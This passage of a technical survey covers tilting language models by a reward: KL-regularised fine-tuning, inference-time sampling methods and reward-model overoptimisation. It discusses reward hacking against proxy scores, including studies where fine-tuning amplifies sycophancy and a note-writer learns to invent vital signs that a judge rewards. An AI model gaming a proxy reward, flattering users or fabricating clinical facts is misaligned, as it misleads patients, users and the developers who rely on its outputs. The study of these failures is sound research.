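Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, use the same two steps to correct a model's statistics, such as how often a protein model produces helices. They look for the model nearest to the original that has the required averages, and estimate the multipliers from the original model's samples before fine-tuning. The estimate fails if no reweighting of the sample can produce those averages. In our example, 100 draws have a 37% chance of containing no rare answer, in which case no multiplier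 can raise its frequency in the sample above zero. In their simulations, this approach failed beyond about 30 simultaneous constraints, while an alternative that penalises the squared error in the averages during training worked with up to 1,000.

### The penalty as an opponent who changes the reward

In robust control, an adversary changes the distribution, subject to a KL penalty. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) shows that the KL penalty in fine-tuning also implies an adversary, but this adversary changes the reward while the developer chooses the distribution.

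Their result follows from the mirror formula for KL divergence. Setting f = Δ/β in that formula and multiplying by β gives

β KL(q||p) = max over Δ of { average of Δ under q - β log(average under p of exp(Δ/β)) }.

Subtracting both sides from the average reward turns the maximum into a minimum:

average of v under q - β KL(q||p) = min over Δ of { average of v - Δ under q + β log(average under p of exp(Δ/β)) }.

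The opponent cuts the reward of each output y by Δ(y), or raises it if Δ(y) is negative, and pays the last term. Adding a constant to every Δ leaves the total unchanged, because the lower reward and the higher payment cancel. We can therefore shift Δ until the payment is zero. This is equivalent to letting the opponent make any change for free as long as

average under p of exp(Δ/β) ≤ 1.

The best score in the mirror formula is log(q/p) plus any constant, so the opponent's best choice is

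Δ(y) = β log(q(y)/p(y)).

The opponent's change to the reward meets the limit exactly, since q/p averages to 1 under p. It lowers the reward of outputs that are more likely under q than under p, and raises the reward of those that are less likely. DPO uses the same expression as its implied reward.

If q is the tilt, Δ(y) equals v(y) - βΛ(1/β), and every output is left with the same reward, βΛ(1/β). In the example with β = 1:

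| Output | Original reward | Opponent's cut | Reward after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | -0.297 | 0.297 |
| Odd | 1 | 0.703 | 0.297 |
| Rare | 3 | 2.703 | 0.297 |

The model now earns 0.297 from any mixture of the three outputs. Neither side can gain by changing only its own choice, so this is a Nash equilibrium. If q is still p, however, the opponent's best choice is to change nothing. The rare answer is then still worth 3 and the ordinary one 0, so the model gains by changing q.

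The tilt therefore guarantees an average reward of at least 0.297 under any change within the opponent's limit. Doubling β lets the opponent double every change but lowers the guaranteed reward to 0.178.

The guarantee does not cover every kind of error, though. Since exp(Δ/β) must average to at most 1, the opponent cannot cut one reward without raising another. Even with unlimited increases elsewhere, the most it can cut from a single output's reward is β log(1/p(y)), which is 0.105 for the ordinary answer and 4.605 for the rare one. A reward model that overestimates some outputs and is right about the rest is always outside the limit. Suppose the rare answer's true reward is 0 instead of 3. The average of exp(Δ) is then 0.99 + 0.01 × exp(3) = 1.191, and the tilt's expected reward is only 0.182. Subtracting the log of that average gives a weaker bound that does hold, 0.297 - log 1.191 =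 0.122.

The limit also depends only on p and β, and neither measures how wrong the reward model is. So the KL penalty protects against a particular set of errors, and a developer would need other evidence that the real errors fall within that set.

Brekelmans and colleagues also clear up a confusion about entropy bonuses, which reward a model for keeping its outputs varied. An entropy bonus leads to the same distribution as a KL penalty with a uniform reference. But with the bonus, the opponent's best change to the reward is β log q(y), which is never positive, so the bonus seems to protect only against rewards being higher than expected. Earlier researchers had even concluded that a stronger bonus could make a model less robust. Restoring the reference distribution to the formula removes both odd results.

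### Tempered tilts and tilts of dependent outputs

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, also raise the original model's probabilities to a power:

q(y) ∝ p(y)^α exp(ηv(y)).

This is a tilt by two scores, the reward with strength η and log p(y) with strength α - 1. Setting α = 1 gives the usual tilt. A higher α gives more weight to how common a reply already was, relative to its reward. In our example with η = 1, the rare answer has probability 0.149 at α = 1, 0.532 at α = 0.5 and 0.002 at α = 2.

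They tested this on multiple-choice science questions with a seven-billion-parameter model that reads text and images. The answers were single letters, so they could compute the tilt exactly. They used an artificial reward that picked the right answer at a rate they controlled, and fitted α and η on 200 questions before testing on 4,041 others. Without the reward, the model was right 63.4% of the time when its answers were sampled and 66.1% when it always gave its most likely answer.

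With an accurate reward, the best α was close to zero, so the tilt depended almost entirely on the reward. With a moderately accurate reward, it depended more on the model. When the reward was right less than 40% of the time, about chance on these questions, the best η was negative because an answer with a high reward was probably wrong. Below that level, accuracy rose again as the reward got worse. Finding the right sign for η requires some questions with known answers, which a developer may not have for the tasks that most need a learned reward.

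All these formulas tilt whole replies, but a language model generates one token at a time. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, derive the tilt step by step for a Markov model, in which each step depends only on a fixed number of preceding tokens. If the total reward is a sum of rewards for individual steps, the tilted model moves from context a to context b with probability

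P(b|a) × exp(η × reward of the step) × h(b)/h(a),

where P is the original model and h is the average, under that model, of exp(η × all the reward still to come). We compute h backwards from the end of the text, where it equals 1.

The factor h lets the tilt take later rewards into account. Suppose the first token is A or B with equal probability and has no reward. No reward follows A, but after B the second token has a reward of 3 with probability 0.1. At η = 1, h is 1 after A and 0.9 + 0.1 × exp(3) = 2.909 after B. The sequence-level tilt therefore gives B a probability of 74%, and its average reward is 1.54. A token-level tilt that uses only each token's own reward still gives B a probability of 50%, and its average reward is 1.04. Average reward minus KL divergence is 0.670 for the sequence-level tilt and 0.534 for the token-level tilt.

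In a long text, the step probabilities settle to a fixed rule except near the end. But most reward models score only the finished reply, and for a real language model h is a sum over too many terms to compute exactly. Balasundaram and Rameshwar also prove that picking the best of n replies approaches the tilt as texts get longer, if n grows exponentially with length. The KL divergence per token shrinks to zero, but the total divergence can still grow.

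## Drawing samples from a tilted language model, 2021 to 2026

Fine-tuning builds the tilt into a model's weights, so changing the score or the strength requires another training run. The alternative is to leave the weights unchanged and tilt the model's outputs during sampling. We can easily compute p(y) exp(ηv(y)) for any reply y, but turning it into a probability requires dividing by Z(η), the sum of this quantity over every possible reply.

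Rejection sampling avoids the sum. It draws a reply from p and accepts it with probability exp(η(v - M)), where v is the reply's score and M is the highest possible score. If it rejects the reply, it draws again, like the judge in the Bayesian view of fine-tuning. The average number of draws per accepted reply is exp(ηM)/Z(η), which is 14.9 in the three-output example at strength 1. With scores between 0 and 1 and a strength of 10, it can reach about 22,000. Most other methods try to steer the text while it is being generated.

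### The exact next-token rule

Let s be the beginning of a reply, and let h(s) be the average of exp(ηv) over all the ways p might finish it. Under the tilt, replies that begin with s have a total probability of p(s)h(s)/Z(η). Dividing this quantity for s followed by token a by the same quantity for s gives the next-token rule:

q(a|s) = p(a|s) × h(sa)/h(s).

h equals exp(ηv) for a finished reply and Z(η) for an empty one. When we multiply the next-token probabilities together, the intermediate values of h cancel and leave the factor exp(ηv)/Z(η), so following the rule token by token reproduces the sequence-level tilt. The Markov formula in the previous section is a special case.

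Suppose the first token is A or B with equal probability. The score after A is 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the score after B is always 1. At strength 1, h(A) = (1 + exp(2))/2 = 4.19 and h(B) = exp(1) = 2.72, so A has probability 4.19/(4.19 + 2.72) = 0.607 under the tilt. Both tokens have a mean score of 1, so a token-level tilt by mean score leaves the probability of A at 0.5.

| | A, score 0 | A, score 2 | B, score 1 | Average score | KL divergence (nats) |
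|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Sequence-level tilt | 0.072 | 0.534 | 0.393 | 1.462 | 0.222 |
| Token-level tilt by mean score | 0.060 | 0.440 | 0.500 | 1.381 | 0.164 |

A weaker sequence-level tilt would reach the average of 1.381 with a KL divergence of only 0.149 nats. The token-level tilt uses more than it needs because it ignores the spread of future scores. For small η, log h is about η times the mean future score plus η²/2 times its variance, and the token-level tilt leaves out the variance term. That term has the same sign whether η is positive or negative. At strength -1 the exact rule also picks A with probability 0.607, this time because A can lead to a score of zero.

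Computing h exactly is the hard part because the number of continuations grows exponentially with the length still to be written, as Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. No algorithm can avoid this difficulty for every score. If the score is 1 for texts that solve some logic puzzle and 0 for all others, sampling from a strong tilt amounts to solving the puzzle. Simple scores can be just as hard. Moitra and colleagues cite a proof for diffusion models, which generate images and other continuous data. It shows that even when the reward is a negative quadratic in a single direction, no efficient algorithm can sample the tilt approximately unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly. Moitra and colleagues themselves show that sampling is tractable for convex rewards that depend on only a few directions.

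### Learning to look ahead

We can train a neural network to estimate h. The original model writes many replies, we score them, and the network learns to predict exp(ηv) from the beginning of each one. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) trains its value functions by this kind of regression, which resembles a method Yang and Klein used in 2021. The paper's target distribution is the original model conditioned on a reply being correct. When scores are 0 or 1, the tilt approaches this distribution as its strength increases.

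With such yes-or-no scores, the mean is enough after all. If V(s) is the probability that a reply beginning with s ends up with a score of 1, then

h(s) = 1 + (exp(η) - 1) V(s).

The exact weight is therefore linear in V, while many published methods use exp(ηV), which can give very different results. Suppose A and B are again equally likely, but replies beginning with A are safe half the time and those beginning with B are always safe. At strength 10, the exact tilt picks A 33% of the time and then nearly always finishes the reply safely, while the token-level tilt picks A only 0.7% of the time. Both make almost every reply safe, but the exact tilt moves 0.288 nats from the original model and the token-level tilt moves 0.658. The token-level tilt changes the probability of A too much here, whereas it changed it too little in the earlier example.

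Errors in the learned h also build up. The KL divergence between two models' replies is the sum of the average divergences at each token, so an error of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 0.5 nats over 500 tokens. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* studies backtracking, which lets the sampler return to an earlier point in the text, as a way to handle imperfect values.

The training data may also lack the rare outputs that contribute most to the average of exp(ηv). In the three-output example at strength 2, that average is 5.60, and the rare answer contributes 4.03 of it. In the 37% of 100-reply batches that contain no rare answer, the estimate is typically about 1.6.

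### One bias for every position

Logit bias takes much less compute. Logits are the numbers from which a model computes its next-token probabilities, and adding b to a token's logit multiplies that token's odds by exp(b). The exact rule adds log h(sa) to the logit of each token a. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* replaces this changing correction with one fixed number per vocabulary token, applied at every position.

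The fixed bias gives the exact tilt if log h(sa) is always the sum of a term that depends only on the token and a term that depends only on the text so far. The bias for a token is estimated from replies the model has already written, as the log of an average of exp(ηv) over the places where the token appears, with each term divided by the token's probability there. A user can therefore learn the bias through a commercial interface that reveals token probabilities, without access to the model's weights. Applying it adds almost no computation to generation.

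Real text is far from meeting the condition, because whether a word like "not" helps or hurts depends on the sentence. The paper proves that the bias still raises the average reward if log h is close enough to the required form. But for scores between 0 and 1 and replies of 500 tokens, the proof requires a total error across the vocabulary of less than about 0.03, which seems unachievable for a real model.

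In tests with the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the bias raised accuracy on competition mathematics from 30.3% to 33.1%. Accuracy on the science benchmark GPQA rose from 22.2% to 28.9%, a gain of only three questions on a 45-question test set. Fine-tuning with about ten million trainable parameters got one more question right than the bias did. The learned bias mostly favoured tidy layout, mathematical notation and stopping at the answer. A second bias, trained to shorten replies, cut Llama's average length from 941 tokens to 864, while fine-tuning cut it to 466. All these tests used the most likely token at each step instead of sampling, so they measure whether the bias is useful, not how closely it approximates the tilt.

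### Choosing among finished replies

Best-of-n sampling draws n replies from the original model and returns the one with the highest score. It needs no training and no access to the model's probabilities. If no two replies have the same score, best-of-n returns y with probability F(y)^n - F⁻(y)^n, where F(y) is the probability that a single draw scores no more than y and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores less.

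Researchers long used the formula log n - (n-1)/n for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the original model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound. With two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.693 nats, but the formula gives 3.6 nats at n = 100 and keeps growing with n. The error is at most 2n(n-1) times the probability of the most likely reply, so the formula is accurate for long replies that almost never repeat but unreliable for short answers.

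Best-of-n needs roughly exp(K + 1) draws to move K nats from the original model, so moving three nats takes about 55 draws and moving ten takes about 60,000. Beirami and colleagues report that dividing the text into blocks and choosing the best candidate for each block gives similar results with an n about ten times smaller.

Khalaf and colleagues proposed a variant, best-of-Poisson, in which the number of draws is itself random. It is one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. If the scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the chosen score x has density

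(μx + 1) exp(μ(x - 1)),

which is close to the exponential density of a tilt. For any average score, best-of-Poisson then needs at most 0.007 nats more than the tilt.

Best-of-n also comes close to the tilt in this setting. Reaching an average reward of 0.8 takes 0.617 nats of KL divergence with the tilt, 0.618 with best-of-Poisson and 0.636 with best-of-4. The practical advantage of best-of-Poisson is finer control, because μ can take any positive value, while n must be a whole number. Khalaf and colleagues use that control to stop optimising before a faulty reward does harm.

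Real scores are not uniform. Khalaf and colleagues convert each score to its percentile, and argue that this loses little generality. But the near-equality then holds for a tilt by percentile, which can differ greatly from a tilt by the score itself. The three-output example, with its scores of 0, 1 and 3, shows how much this can matter:

| Method | Average draws | Ordinary | Odd | Rare | Average score | KL divergence (nats) |
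|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt of strength 1.024, by rejection | 15.8 | 0.659 | 0.183 | 0.158 | 0.658 | 0.361 |
| Best-of-7 | 7 | 0.478 | 0.454 | 0.068 | 0.658 | 0.562 |
| Best-of-Poisson, μ = 6.24 | 7.24 | 0.482 | 0.448 | 0.070 | 0.658 | 0.554 |

Both selection methods use only the ranking of the scores, so they would behave the same if the rare answer scored 30 instead of 3. They reach the average mainly by giving the odd answer five times as often, and they move over 50% further from the original model than the tilt does.

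Soft best-of-n uses the sizes of the scores. It draws n replies and picks one with probability proportional to exp(ηv), so the distribution of its output approaches the tilt as n grows. It can only return a reply it has drawn, and the rare answer appears among n draws with probability 1 - 0.99^n. The tilt of strength 1 gives that answer probability 0.149, so soft best-of-n cannot match that tilt with fewer than 17 draws.

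### Reweighting unfinished texts

Soft best-of-n finishes every reply before comparing them, and so spends most of its effort on texts that were unpromising from the start. Sequential Monte Carlo compares them along the way. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, adapted it to language models with a learned estimate of h, which they call a twist function. (This is a different Zhao from the one in the chi-squared debate.)

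The method keeps K partial texts. At each step it extends every text by one token, which the simplest version draws from the original model, and weights the text by the ratio of its new estimate of h to the previous one. It then draws K texts with replacement, in proportion to their weights, which copies promising texts and drops weak ones. At the last token, it uses the true exp(ηv) instead of the estimate.

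This last step corrects errors in the lookahead. Take the first example with A and B, and suppose the estimate of h is exp(mean score), which is 2.72 for both tokens. Of 1,000 texts, about 500 begin with A, and half of those end with a score of 2. The final weights are exp(v)/2.72:

| Ending | Number of texts | Weight | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, score 0 | 250 | 0.368 | 92 |
| A, score 2 | 250 | 2.718 | 680 |
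| B, score 1 | 500 | 1.000 | 500 |

Texts that begin with A hold 772 of the 1,272 units of weight, or 0.607, as in the exact tilt. With enough texts, the method therefore converges to the tilt even if the lookahead is poor, though a better lookahead reduces the number of texts needed. If the estimate of h is exact and guides the choice of each token, all the weights are equal and a single text is enough. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) describes the ideal lookahead as the solution of a Bellman equation, the standard recursion for values in reinforcement learning, and notes that computing it is intractable in practice.

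Multiplying the average weights from all the steps gives an unbiased estimate of Z(η), so the method is also useful for estimating rare events. Zhao and colleagues use such estimates to check other samplers. The logarithm of the estimate is on average below log Z(η), which gives a lower bound. If a true sample from the tilt is available, a related estimate gives an upper bound. The sum of the KL divergences between the sampler and the tilt in both directions is at most the gap between the two bounds. Measuring both directions can reveal that a fine-tuned model no longer produces some kinds of good reply, which measuring only one may miss. Zhao and colleagues found the method effective for drawing undesirable outputs, writing reviews with a chosen sentiment and filling gaps in text.

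*Sampling for Quality* (2026) uses no trained twist function. It estimates the lookahead by letting the model continue each partial text, and uses further random corrections to improve weak partial texts. On 82 programming problems from HumanEval, with the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, best-of-n and a version without lookahead soon stopped improving as they used more tokens, while the full method kept improving. This is good evidence that lookahead makes better use of computing power, though solving more problems does not show that the samples follow the tilted distribution. The trial continuations take a lot of computation, and the paper lists reducing it as a priority for future work.

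### Intervening only below a safety threshold

A tilt changes probabilities throughout a reply, even if the reply would have been safe without it. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) aimed to leave such replies unchanged. A small network uses the model's internal state to estimate V, the probability that the finished reply will be safe. The model draws a token as usual and keeps it if V is at least a threshold c. Otherwise it draws up to 39 more times and keeps the first token that passes, or the one with the highest V if none does.

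Apart from that fallback, the filter removes the tokens below the threshold and rescales the rest. This gives the next-token distribution closest to the model's in KL divergence among those that never use the removed tokens. In the example where replies beginning with A are safe half the time, a threshold of 0.3 allows A but blocks its unsafe endings. This makes every reply safe without changing those that would already have been safe. The divergence is 0.347 nats, between the exact tilt's 0.288 and the token-level tilt's 0.658.

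If V is exact and a prompt's replies are safe with probability V₀, the chance that the filter interferes with a safe reply is at most

c/(1-c) × (1-V₀)/V₀.

The proof uses the ratio of the current odds that the reply will be unsafe, (1-V)/V, to those odds at the start. This ratio begins at 1, and its average over safe replies stays at 1 at every step. By Ville's inequality, the chance that such a ratio ever reaches k is at most 1/k. V can fall below c only if the ratio exceeds (1-c)/c × V₀/(1-V₀). With V₀ = 0.9 and c = 0.3, this threshold is 21, so the chance that V ever falls below c for a safe reply is at most 4.8%.

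A learned V is never exact, so Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold c from data. They take safe replies from the original model, record the lowest estimated V in each, and choose c so that at most a target fraction of these minima fall below it. The guarantee then holds for any estimator, provided the new prompts resemble those used to set the threshold, though a poor estimator makes the filter less useful. In the tests, the rate of needless interventions was close to the target.

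On HH-RLHF, a public set of conversations for safety training, the original model's replies were harmless 84% of the time.

| Target rate of needless interventions | Replies left unchanged | Harmless | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 83.0% | 50.0% |
| 25% | 64% | 89.5% | 47.5% |
| 45% | 44% | 93.5% | 45.0% |
| 65% | 31% | 96.0% | 43.0% |
| 85% | 13% | 96.0% | 42.0% |

At the 5% target, safety did not measurably improve. It improved clearly only when the filter was allowed to disturb a quarter or more of the safe replies, which weakens the argument that the filter leaves good replies alone. Generation slowed from 69 tokens per second at the lowest target to 45 at the highest. The fall in helpfulness is within the noise, and it is hard to interpret because the test counts a refusal to help with a crime as unhelpful.

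Einbinder and colleagues compared the filter with controlled decoding, which applies a token-level tilt by exp(ηV) to 40 sampled tokens. These are the percentages of harmless replies:

| Dataset | Original model | Token-level tilt | Value filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% |

They then added random noise to the estimates of V, and the filter did better in 14 of 15 comparisons, three of which had no noise. In theory, the filter resists errors because only tokens near the threshold can be misclassified, whereas a tilt exponentiates every error. But the tilt in this test had a strength of only 0.2. Since V lies between 0 and 1, this tilt could change the odds between two tokens by at most 22%. Einbinder and colleagues' bound implies that an error of 0.1 in V can shift at most 1% of the probability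 at this strength, compared with 46% at strength 10. The experiment therefore compares a firm filter with a very weak tilt, and gives little evidence about how noise affects a strong tilt.

Across a wider range of settings, with strengths up to 10, the filter kept replies much more similar to the original model's than the other methods did at a given level of safety. It balanced safety and helpfulness about as well as the other methods or better, with no advantage on PKU-SafeRLHF. However, the similarity measure favours the filter, because the filter keeps the model's own draw whenever it can, while controlled decoding draws again at every token and would produce a different text even at zero strength.

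The same Llama model also supplied the safety labels for training the filter and judged the results. Its labels matched human labels on 91% of a sample of 280, but any systematic errors it makes would affect both training and testing. The theory guarantees higher average safety only when V is exact, and individual replies can become less safe. In three of the six published examples, the filter turned a safe reply into an unsafe one.

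## Tilting by a score that is partly wrong, 2022 to 2026

Even a perfect sampler for the tilted distribution can't correct errors in the score. In practice the score is usually a proxy, such as a reward model's estimate of what people would prefer, so tilting favours outputs that the proxy overrates as well as outputs that are really good. Tilting usually helps when it is mild but often does harm when it is strong.

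### The covariance rule

Let v be the proxy score and r the true score. The average true score under the tilt of strength η is

Σ p(y) r(y) exp(ηv(y)) / Z(η).

Differentiating this with respect to η gives

(average of r × v) - (average of r) × (average of v),

with all three averages taken under the current tilt. This is the covariance of the true score with the proxy. A little more tilting therefore helps if the two scores still rise together among the outputs that the tilted model now gives, and it hurts if they move in opposite directions there.

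*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives the matching formula for the full shift away from p. The change in the average of any quantity equals the covariance under p between that quantity and exp(ηv), divided by Z(η). If the quantity indicates whether a reply flatters the user, fine-tuning increases flattery exactly when this covariance is positive.

If the rare answer in the three-output example is worthless, the true scores are 0, 1 and 0, while the proxy scores are still 0, 1 and 3.

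| Strength | Average proxy score | Average true score | Covariance | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.120 | 0.090 | 0.079 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.259 | 0.136 | 0.101 | 0.040 |
| 1 | 0.630 | 0.182 | 0.067 | 0.333 |
| 1.27 | 1.000 | 0.192 | 0 | 0.756 |
| 2 | 2.280 | 0.119 | -0.152 | 2.838 |
| 3 | 2.925 | 0.022 | -0.042 | 4.346 |

The proxy looks good at first because its correlation with the true score under p is 0.68. The true average doubles by strength 1.27 and then falls sharply, while the proxy average keeps rising. Tilting by the true score would have raised the true average to 0.580 at the same KL divergence of 0.756 nats.

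We can also write the proxy as the true score r plus an error e. The covariance is then the variance of r plus the covariance of r with e. If r and e are independent under p, they stay independent under every tilt, because exp(η(r + e)) is the product of exp(ηr) and exp(ηe). The rate of change is then the variance of r, which is never negative. Independent errors therefore waste KL divergence but cannot make the true score fall, as long as the tilt exists, which it does not for very heavy-tailed errors. The true score can fall only if the errors are largest where the outputs are worst.

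### Rise and fall in experiments

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern using a six-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on comparisons labelled by the large model. Optimising against a proxy first raised the large model's score for the outputs and then lowered it.

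Gao and colleagues found that the true gain from best-of-n sampling followed x(a - bx), where x is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b depend on the proxy. They chose this formula from data with up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results with up to 60,000. The gain followed x(a - b log x) for reinforcement learning, which used far more divergence for the same gain. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping early, although they warned that this might depend on their training settings. They also noted that independent, normally distributed noise could not explain the eventual decline in the true score.

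The pattern also appears without a separately trained reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the true score.

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If true scores are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, and about m comparisons bear on a given prompt, then under a KL budget ρ

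gain in true score ≤ σ √(2 × min{ρ, log(1 + 2m)}).

The limit from ρ is the small-budget formula from robust control, which is exact for normal scores. The limit from m exists because m comparisons involve at most 2m replies, and the highest of 2m normal scores is unlikely to be far above the mean. With 300 relevant comparisons, a budget above log 601, or 6.4 nats, cannot raise the ceiling. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the ceiling by only 17%.

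Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation for both tilting and best-of-n. However, the theory treats each reply's score as independent, so a comparison gives information only about the replies in it, whereas real reward models generalise to other replies. The bound also predicts only that gains level off, so a developer can't use it to predict when the true score will start to fall.

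### Choosing a hedged strength

Khalaf and colleagues study the same decline in methods that choose among finished replies. They call it inference-time reward hacking when the true score falls while the proxy score and KL divergence keep rising. The hacking threshold is the strength at which the true score peaks.

For a tilt, the covariance rule puts the threshold where the covariance is zero. For best-of-n, let u be a reply's percentile by proxy score, from 0 to 1, and r(u) the true score at that percentile. The best n solves

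∫ r(u) (1 + n log u) u^(n-1) du = 0.

For soft best-of-n, applied to the percentiles, the covariance of r and u within each batch of replies must average to zero over batches.

The HedgeTune algorithm takes a sample of replies with both proxy and true scores, converts the proxy scores to percentiles and solves the relevant equation numerically. In the paper's illustration, the true score r(u) at proxy percentile u is proportional to u^12 (1 - u), which peaks near the 92nd percentile. With r scaled to a maximum of 1, the average true score is 0.19 for a single draw, 0.68 for the best of 12 or 13, and 0.32 for the best of 80.

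Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that is too strong: for any bounded true score, the average true score has at most one peak or trough as the strength grows. Suppose the true score is 1 between the 50th and 60th percentiles and above the 99.9th, and 0 elsewhere. The best-of-n average then rises from 0.101 at n = 1 to 0.112 at n = 2, falls to 0.014 at n = 12, and rises again to 0.632 at n = 1,000. The proof fails because it counts the sign changes of a function that itself varies with the strength. For tilting and best-of-n, a single peak is guaranteed if r(u) rises to one peak and then falls. Otherwise, an algorithm that looks for a zero derivative can settle on a minor peak, or even on the worst strength.

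In Khalaf and colleagues' first experiment, a Pythia model generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post. The proxy agreed with the true score except among the top-scoring summaries, where they reversed it. Even with only the top 5% reversed, soft best-of-n at the hedged strength beat plain best-of-n by about 10% once n reached roughly 50.

The second experiment used proxies with 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons from a larger reward model. Each proxy scored 12,600 replies to each of 800 prompts. Hacking was worse when the proxy was trained on fewer comparisons or when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Where hacking occurred, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen strength reached the same peak as best-of-n and then stayed almost level. Some proxies lowered the true score from the start, so the best strength was zero. In other runs the true score fell or stayed flat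 and then rose at large n, and searching for a zero derivative is risky in these cases.

### Choosing which outputs to label

Hedging limits the damage from the proxy's errors without correcting them. A developer with a small budget for expert labels could correct the proxy instead, but must first decide which outputs the experts should label. Ordinary outputs of the original model are a poor choice when the proxy overrates something rare. In the example, eight outputs drawn from p have only an 8% chance of including the rare answer.

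In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) developed envelope sampling for this problem. An automated judge gives the score v. The developer draws outputs from a query distribution c, has experts label them, uses the labels to repair the judge's score, and tilts the original model by the repaired score.

Let D be the error that remains, the true score minus the repaired one. The regret is how far the result falls short of tilting by the true score, measured by average true score minus KL divergence over η. Kullback's identity makes the regret 1/η times the KL divergence of the model we get from the one we want. To bound it, we add the error back gradually, tilting by the repaired score plus tD as t goes from 0 to 1. The log-partition function along this path has second derivative η² times the variance of D under the current tilt, which we write Var_t(D).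 Taylor's theorem then gives

regret = η ∫ (1 - t) Var_t(D) dt, with t from 0 to 1.

Suppose that no tilt on the path makes any output more than C times as likely as it is under c. Then Var_t(D) is at most C times the variance of D under c, and

regret ≤ (η/2) × C × (variance of D under c).

In the example at strength 1 with no repair and c = p, C is 14.9 and the variance is 0.089. The bound is 0.665, and the true regret is 0.295.

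C depends on the true score, which is unknown, so an assumption is needed instead. Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that the true and repaired scores both stay close to the judge's. Each score's difference from the judge's must have a standard deviation of at most M under the judge-optimised model, which is the original model tilted by v. That difference may also vary by at most S between any two outputs. They concede that this assumption "typically cannot be verified".

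For each output y, let e(y) be the highest probability that any tilt allowed by the assumption gives y. The worst-case C is the largest value of e(y)/c(y). It is at least the average of e(y)/c(y) under c, which equals the sum of e(y) over all outputs. C reaches this lower bound when c is proportional to e, and that choice of c is the envelope.

The most effective way to promote a single output is to raise its score alone, as far as M and S permit. If the judge-optimised model gives the output probability s, this leads to

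e = s / (s + (1 - s) exp(-ησ)), with σ = min( M/√(s(1 - s)), S ).

Computing the envelope therefore requires only the judge-optimised model's probabilities. In the example, the smallest limits that allow the true score are M = 1.07 and S = 3.

| Source of outputs to label | Ordinary | Odd | Rare | Worst-case C | Chance that 8 labels include the rare answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 77.9 | 8% |
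| Judge-optimised model | 0.669 | 0.182 | 0.149 | 5.2 | 73% |
| Envelope | 0.379 | 0.311 | 0.310 | 2.5 | 95% |

We can sample from the envelope by drawing from the judge-optimised model and accepting each output with probability exp(-ηS) × e/s. We can also fine-tune with a bonus of log(e/s)/η added to the judge's score.

The clinical experiment asked a four-billion-parameter Qwen model to write notes from transcripts of doctors' appointments. The judge rewarded complete notes, including vital signs such as blood pressure, and so overrated notes that invented them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra stood in for the physicians. Another OpenAI model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes, and DPO then trained the note-writer against the new judge. These are the results after 128 updates, averaged over three runs:

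| | Untrained model | Labels from original model | Labels from envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality (0 to 1) | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |
| Notes with three or more invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
| Completeness, by the original judge | 0.830 | 0.875 | 0.852 |

Envelope labels clearly prevented the damage, but the gain over the untrained model is within the noise. The envelope's special weighting did not account for the benefit. After 64 updates, labelling plain samples from the judge-optimised model gave a quality of 0.680, compared with 0.666 for the envelope and 0.589 for labels from the original model, and it also left fewer unsupported claims. The two better methods had picked 17 of the same 24 notes.

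Each question in the second experiment had only two possible answers, so the tilt could be exact. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model answered trivia questions after the user had suggested a wrong answer, and the judge's instructions favoured agreement. Tilting by the judge with strength 4 raised the error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. After 256 labels, the rate was still 33.5% with labels from the original model, but 4.8% with labels from the judge-optimised model and 2.1% with the envelope.

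The weighting matters most when the judge overrates several rare outputs by different amounts. In a simulation with four such outputs, the judge-optimised model kept producing the most overrated one, so the other three were rarely labelled. Sampling from the envelope produced all four. But Dandapanthula and colleagues used the true score to set M and S in that simulation, and drawing one envelope sample by rejection would have taken about 13 million attempts. They have not yet shown that the fine-tuning method works at scale for language models.

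The guarantee also gave no useful protection in the clinical experiment. Both scores lay between 0 and 1, M was 1 and S was at least 2, so the assumption was certain to hold because it allowed every possible error. But C equals the acceptance rate times exp(ηS), which is at least about 400 million with η at 10 and a target acceptance rate of 80%. A smaller S would give a useful bound, but would require assuming that the judge is nearly right about everything.

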